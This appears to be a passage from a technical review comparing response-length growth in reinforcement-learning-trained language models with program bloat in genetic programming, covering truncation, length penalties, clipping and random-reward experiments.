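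Zeng and colleagues also trained Mistral-Small-24B on short worked solutions for 100 or 500 steps before reinforcement learning. Both versions started with higher accuracy than the base model, but reached lower maximum accuracy and shorter maximum lengths during reinforcement learning. The 500-step version was more limited than the 100-step version, and its checking and listing of cases declined late in training. Since the model and the later training were the same, this is good evidence that human-written examples can restrain growth in length. The shorter outputs probably also left out some useful text.

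### Seeded populations in genetic programming

The closest counterpart in genetic programming is a *seeded* population, which starts with selected programs instead of purely random ones. Langdon and Nordin (2000), in *Seeding GP Populations*, began with programs that already matched the training data perfectly and evolved them to work better on new data. They tried this on image compression, two medical classification problems and consumer profiling.

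According to the counting argument, programs would grow from the beginning if the starting programs were perfect and selection used fitness alone, because fitness could no longer improve. But Langdon and Nordin selected for both fitness and size, so their experiment can't show whether seeding prevents bloat when size is ignored.

Ahmad and Helmuth (2018) compared ordinary random starting populations with those produced by two new seeding methods and an older method that enforces diversity. On five programming problems, they found no significant differences in success or population diversity. They attribute this to *lexicase selection*, which chooses parents by considering test cases one at a time in random order. In their runs, it seemed to produce similar populations quickly from any starting population. If program size behaved the same way, the seeds' influence on it would also fade quickly,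 but they didn't compare program sizes.

Seeding also differs from pre-training in how new candidates arise. A seeded population contains good programs, but crossover and mutation still cut and join them without regard to how people write code. A language model produces each new response from probabilities it learned from text, including the probability of stopping. A better comparison would start two size-neutral searches from the same short, human-written programs. One would make random changes, and the other would draw its changes from a model of human code. If programs grew steadily only in the search with random changes, that would support the idea that learned probabilities restrain bloat.

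## Growth on problems where extra length earns nothing

The best place to look for bloat is on problems the model already solves every time, because a longer response can't earn more reward. In their work on truncating long responses, Wu and colleagues picked out problems for which every response was correct at the start of training, then tracked the mean response length on that set.

GRPO makes no update on these problems, because every advantage is zero. Yet responses to them grew longer during training. Responses to test problems also grew, so the model had not merely memorised long answers to its training problems. Supervised training, in which the model imitates examples instead of learning from rewards, produced the same growth from the same starting model.

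The model may not have solved some of the chosen problems every time. If it solves a problem 99% of the time, a group of 32 responses will all be correct about 72% of the time, and later groups could include an occasional failure that affects the update. Such failures probably don't explain the growth, because they tend to be longer than successes, and GRPO's division by length favours short responses when accuracy is high.

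Wu and colleagues also counted "reasoning words" such as "wait", "however" and "check". The counts rose on problems the model always solved and rose more on problems it solved less than 60% of the time. But the list includes "then", "so", "next" and "therefore", whose counts would rise in almost any longer text. The rate of reasoning words per thousand tokens would be better evidence of a change in reasoning habits.

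### Habits from harder problems

Wu and colleagues attribute the growth to carry-over from hard problems, where hesitating and checking help. Suppose the model rechecks 20% of its answers on both hard and easy problems. Rechecking raises accuracy from 30% to 40% on hard problems, while accuracy is always 100% on easy ones. Each round of full selection on the hard problems multiplies the odds of rechecking by 4/3, so after five rounds the model rechecks about 51% of its answers. If a recheck takes 300 tokens, responses to easy problems grow by about 94 tokens on average, although no easy problem contributed to the training.

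A real model can partly distinguish easy problems from hard ones, so the habit should spread less than in this example. This is consistent with the smaller growth on easy problems.

The growth almost certainly carried over from other problems, since problems with zero advantage can't change the parameters themselves, but it's less clear what carried over. Wu and colleagues used a loss that divides by response length, which lengthens wrong answers on hard problems. That tendency could have spread to easy problems, but so could a useful habit. Repeating the measurement with Dr. GRPO would help distinguish these explanations. The supervised run doesn't show which is right, because a model that imitates long examples will write more whether or not the examples are useful.

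In Price's theorem, this growth belongs to the transmission term. We can treat the old model's responses to one solved problem as parents and the new model's responses as their children. The parents all have the same reward, so the covariance between length and reward is zero, and any change in mean length must come from a difference between parents and children. Langdon's crossover had no size bias, so the transmission term averaged zero in his runs. In a language model, it can be positive while training on other problems encourages longer responses.

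Drift among equally fit programs has no consistent direction, so the growth that Wu and colleagues found resembles bloat in its outcome but not in its proposed cause. Bloat arises from selection among programs for the same task, whereas carry-over is closer to what biologists call pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits. The two causes should also have different effects later in training. If carry-over is responsible, responses to easy problems should stop growing once longer responses to hard problems stop earning more reward.

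### Truncating the longest responses to solved problems

The truncation method, which cuts only unusually long responses to fully solved problems, experimentally tests carry-over in the opposite direction. Wu and colleagues trained the small R1-Distill model with the full method and with parts of it changed, always with a cap of about 8,000 tokens.

| Version | AIME 2024 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 52.2%, 5,151 tokens | 80.6%, 3,140 tokens |
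| No truncation | 51.5%, 6,879 tokens | 81.3%, 4,851 tokens |
| Truncation on all problems, solved or not | 47.8%, 5,071 tokens | 79.7%, 3,014 tokens |
| Token average instead of division by length | 49.5%, 6,334 tokens | 79.4%, 3,964 tokens |

Truncation reduced length by 25% on AIME and 35% on AMC, and changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The model solves only about half of AIME, so the pressure to be brief on easy problems must have also shortened its outputs on hard ones. This is stronger evidence than the original growth curves that length habits are shared between easy and hard problems, because the two runs differ only in the truncation.

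When the researchers truncated outliers on every problem, responses were only slightly shorter than with the full method, but AIME accuracy fell by more than four points. Unusually long responses to unsolved problems evidently contain useful work more often than those to solved problems. Lowering the outlier threshold from three standard deviations to one or two made training collapse.

Replacing the division by length with an average over tokens made AIME responses 23% longer. So the division probably kept responses shorter in these runs, as it can when many responses are correct. It may have had a different effect in the runs where length grew.

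The paper's headline figure, a 78% reduction in tokens on AIME 2024, compares the original model with one trained under the tighter 4,000-token cap. Truncation accounts for only part of this reduction, since training under the 8,000-token cap reduced the mean from 15,498 to 6,879 tokens even without it.

A run on the newer Qwen3-4B mostly avoids this problem because its cap was about 32,000 tokens, roughly the same as the test limit. On MATH500, mean length fell from 5,197 to 2,203 tokens, while accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.0%. On AIME 2024, mean length fell from 14,407 to 11,487 tokens, and accuracy rose from 73.4% to 74.1%.

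### How much reasoning is redundant

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, obtained similar savings by changing the reward. They multiplied each response's reward by

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

where $\ell$ is the response's length, $\bar\ell$ is the average for its group and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A wrong response earns zero at any length, so the model can't gain by writing a short wrong answer. After 800 steps, this model averaged 2,405 tokens on MATH500 with 88.7% accuracy, while ordinary GRPO averaged 5,788 tokens with 87.2%.

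The GRPO objective in this comparison, as written, sums over tokens without dividing by length. If the code matches the formula, dividing by length can't explain why the ordinary model used more than twice as many tokens.

Another way to measure redundancy is to interrupt a model without retraining it. Wu and colleagues compare their models with several such methods. DEER ends the reasoning once the model appears confident of an answer, and NoThinking has the model skip most of its reasoning. The table shows changes relative to the ordinary model, except for the rescaled reward, which is compared with ordinary GRPO. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

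| Method | MATH500 tokens | MATH500 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation in training, Qwen3-4B | −58% | +0.7 | −20% | +0.7 |
| Rescaled reward | −58% | +1.5 | −32% | +3.0 |
| DEER, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −47% | −2.4 | −25% | −5.9 |
| NoThinking, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −79% | −11.6 | −66% | −28.4 |

Both training methods removed more than half the text on MATH500 and much less on the harder AIME problems, as we would expect if most of the redundancy is on problems the model already solves. However, retraining can replace poor reasoning with better reasoning, so shorter output afterward doesn't prove that the original text was useless to the original model. Early stopping is closer to deleting instructions from an evolved program, and it reduced accuracy somewhat. The AIME losses are fairly uncertain because the test is small.

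Evolved programs contain far more dead material, over 99% of the instructions in Langdon's multiplexer example.

Some individual responses are much longer than the problem requires. One problem asks for $xy$, given that $\log_x(y^x)=\log_y(x^{4y})=10$. Multiplying the two expressions gives $4xy=100$, so the answer is 25. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model used 22,514 tokens to solve it, and the model trained with truncation used 959.

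Models trained to write shorter responses can lose different amounts of accuracy even when their responses are similar in length. Li, Lou and colleagues also tried a hard 4,000-token limit and an earlier penalty that applies only to correct responses. On MATH500, the model trained with the limit averaged 1,438 tokens and scored 86.5%, while the model trained with the penalty averaged 1,265 tokens and scored 60.5%. The penalty had probably taught the model to leave out steps it needed.

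### Accuracy and length across trained models

Nohara and colleagues often found that accuracy rose with response length, reached a peak and then levelled off or fell. They trained the small R1-Distill model with three kinds of length penalty, each at several strengths. On all four mathematics tests, the most accurate version gave responses of intermediate length, and the versions with the longest responses did worse. These differences suggest that added text can affect accuracy.

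One of the penalties, ALP, subtracts from the reward an amount proportional to both response length and the model's accuracy on the problem. Like the truncation method, it therefore pushes hardest for shorter responses on problems the model already solves. The best ALP version of Qwen3-4B-Base beat the unpenalized model on AIME 2024 with about half the tokens.

A penalty can change more than length, but the results still limit what selection for correct answers can explain. If the model with shorter responses also earned more reward on the training problems, that reward did not require longer responses, yet 320 steps of ordinary training had not produced such a model.

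To find out why accuracy falls, Nohara and colleagues measured *mode leakage*, the average share of samples that differ from the model's most common answer. In Qwen3-4B-Base, it rose steadily with response length. In the other two models, it was high when responses were very short, lowest near the most accurate versions, and higher again when responses were long.

A made-up example shows how accuracy can fall while the most common answer is correct more often. Suppose a model's most common answer is correct on half of the problems, and 90% of its samples agree with that answer. Counting only those samples, its accuracy is 45%. If longer reasoning makes the most common answer correct on 60% of problems but lowers agreement to 70%, accuracy calculated the same way falls to 42%.

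### Tasks where responses shrink

Useless text doesn't always accumulate during training. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) reports that responses on the longest-increasing-subsequence task quickly shortened when the reward depended only on the answer. In this task, the model must find the longest increasing sequence it can pick from a list of numbers without changing their order. Adding a reward for format kept responses close to the base model's length.

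The two models reached similar accuracy, so the longer responses seem to have earned almost nothing beyond the format reward. With that reward, nearly every response contained Python code, compared with 35.1% for the base model. But the model didn't follow the code step by step to get its answer, so the code may well be redundant. When the reward ignored format, responses got shorter.

The audio model discussed earlier is a second case. In the ordinary GRPO run, Yu and colleagues found that its average output length stayed level briefly and then fell almost to zero by the end of training, although accuracy had improved. This average confirms what the single printed answer suggested.

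Neither result fits the idea that search generally moves towards long responses because they are more numerous. The results also don't show that useless text always disappears. Longer responses may have been less accurate early on, or the training settings may have favoured short ones.

### Random rewards

Langdon could turn selection off by giving every program the same fitness. The closest equivalent for a language model is to reward responses at random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, giving each response a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. They used GRPO with 16 responses per problem and no penalty for drifting from the original model.

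Problems that the model always solves stop changing it, but random rewards don't, because some responses in a group usually get positive advantages and others get negative ones. But a response's length doesn't affect which it gets, so the average advantage is zero at every length and stays zero when divided by length. A response that hits the length cap is as likely to be rewarded as any other.

| Possible influence on length | Solved problem | Random reward |
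|---|---|---|
| Selection for correct answers | None | None on average |
| Division by length | None | None on average |
| Length cap | None if all responses finish | None on average |
| Clipping | None | Possible |
| Random drift | None | Present |
| Useful habits from other problems | Possible | None |

The entries for a solved problem cover only that problem's own contribution to training. Shao and colleagues confirmed that a reward of zero for every response leaves the model unchanged. With random rewards, the model should drift roughly like the random walk in Langdon's runs without selection, unless clipping pushes it in a particular direction.

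The main measurements in the random-reward experiments were of accuracy, code use and token probabilities, not length. After 300 steps, accuracy on MATH500 had risen by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. The share of responses containing Python code rose from 65% to as much as 95.6%. Before training, responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time and those without it 28.0%, so using code more often could raise accuracy. The random reward didn't favor code, so a habit can become much more common even when the reward doesn't select for it. Checking or repetition might spread in the same way, but the code results don't show that they did.

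Shao and colleagues attribute the change to clipping. They argue that clipping strengthens common choices because rare tokens reach their upper limit much sooner. In their experiments, average token probability rose with clipping and stayed fairly constant without it.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute part of this account. They derive a bound on the effect of clipping and conclude that the effect is too small to provide a meaningful learning signal. They agree that clipping makes the model's choices more predictable, but find that this alone doesn't improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, whereas Shao and colleagues saw little or no benefit outside the Qwen family.

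The bound also assumes that all responses have the same length, so it can't show whether clipping favours long or short ones. Clipping's effect on entropy, a measure of how varied the responses are, is more informative. To a first approximation, entropy changes by minus the covariance between a response's log-probability and its advantage. Random rewards make that covariance zero, yet Chen and colleagues observed that entropy fell when clipping was active. Clipping can therefore change a model's behaviour in a consistent direction even when rewards are random.

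If clipping strengthens common choices, its effect on length should depend on what the model usually does after reaching an answer. Suppose a model stops 80% of the time and otherwise checks again, facing the same choice after each check. It averages 0.25 extra checks, and if clipping raises the probability of stopping to 90%, the average falls to 0.11. A model that stops only 20% of the time averages four checks, and if clipping lowers that probability to 10%, the average rises to nine. Clipping could therefore shorten one model's responses and lengthen another's. Researchers could test this conjecture by plotting length under random rewards for a base model and a distilled one.

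Other experiments also suggest that the starting model matters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training two checkpoints on the same responses with the same random rewards. One improved more than the other, and which responses happened to earn rewards can't explain the difference. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that correct rewards made Qwen models use less code, while random rewards did little to reduce it. Llama almost never wrote code before or after training, even on the logic tasks where random rewards helped, so more code can't explain all the gains.

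Some of the improvement on MATH500 may come from memorized problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the test's problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The review treats it as unresolved whether clipping, memorized test problems or differences in model strength explain the gains. If random rewards mainly bring out memorized answers, accuracy gains under them are very weak evidence of how useful longer reasoning is.

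Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways to test its effect. In one, they deleted it from the loss. Results varied greatly between random seeds, and some runs still reached high accuracy. In another, they changed the batch sizes so that each batch of responses produced only one update, and accuracy stayed within a steady range. Those runs also made only one-eighth as many updates, so they had less opportunity to drift. Length could also vary greatly between runs without growing consistently. If so, a single run in which length rises under random rewards would not be evidence of bloat.
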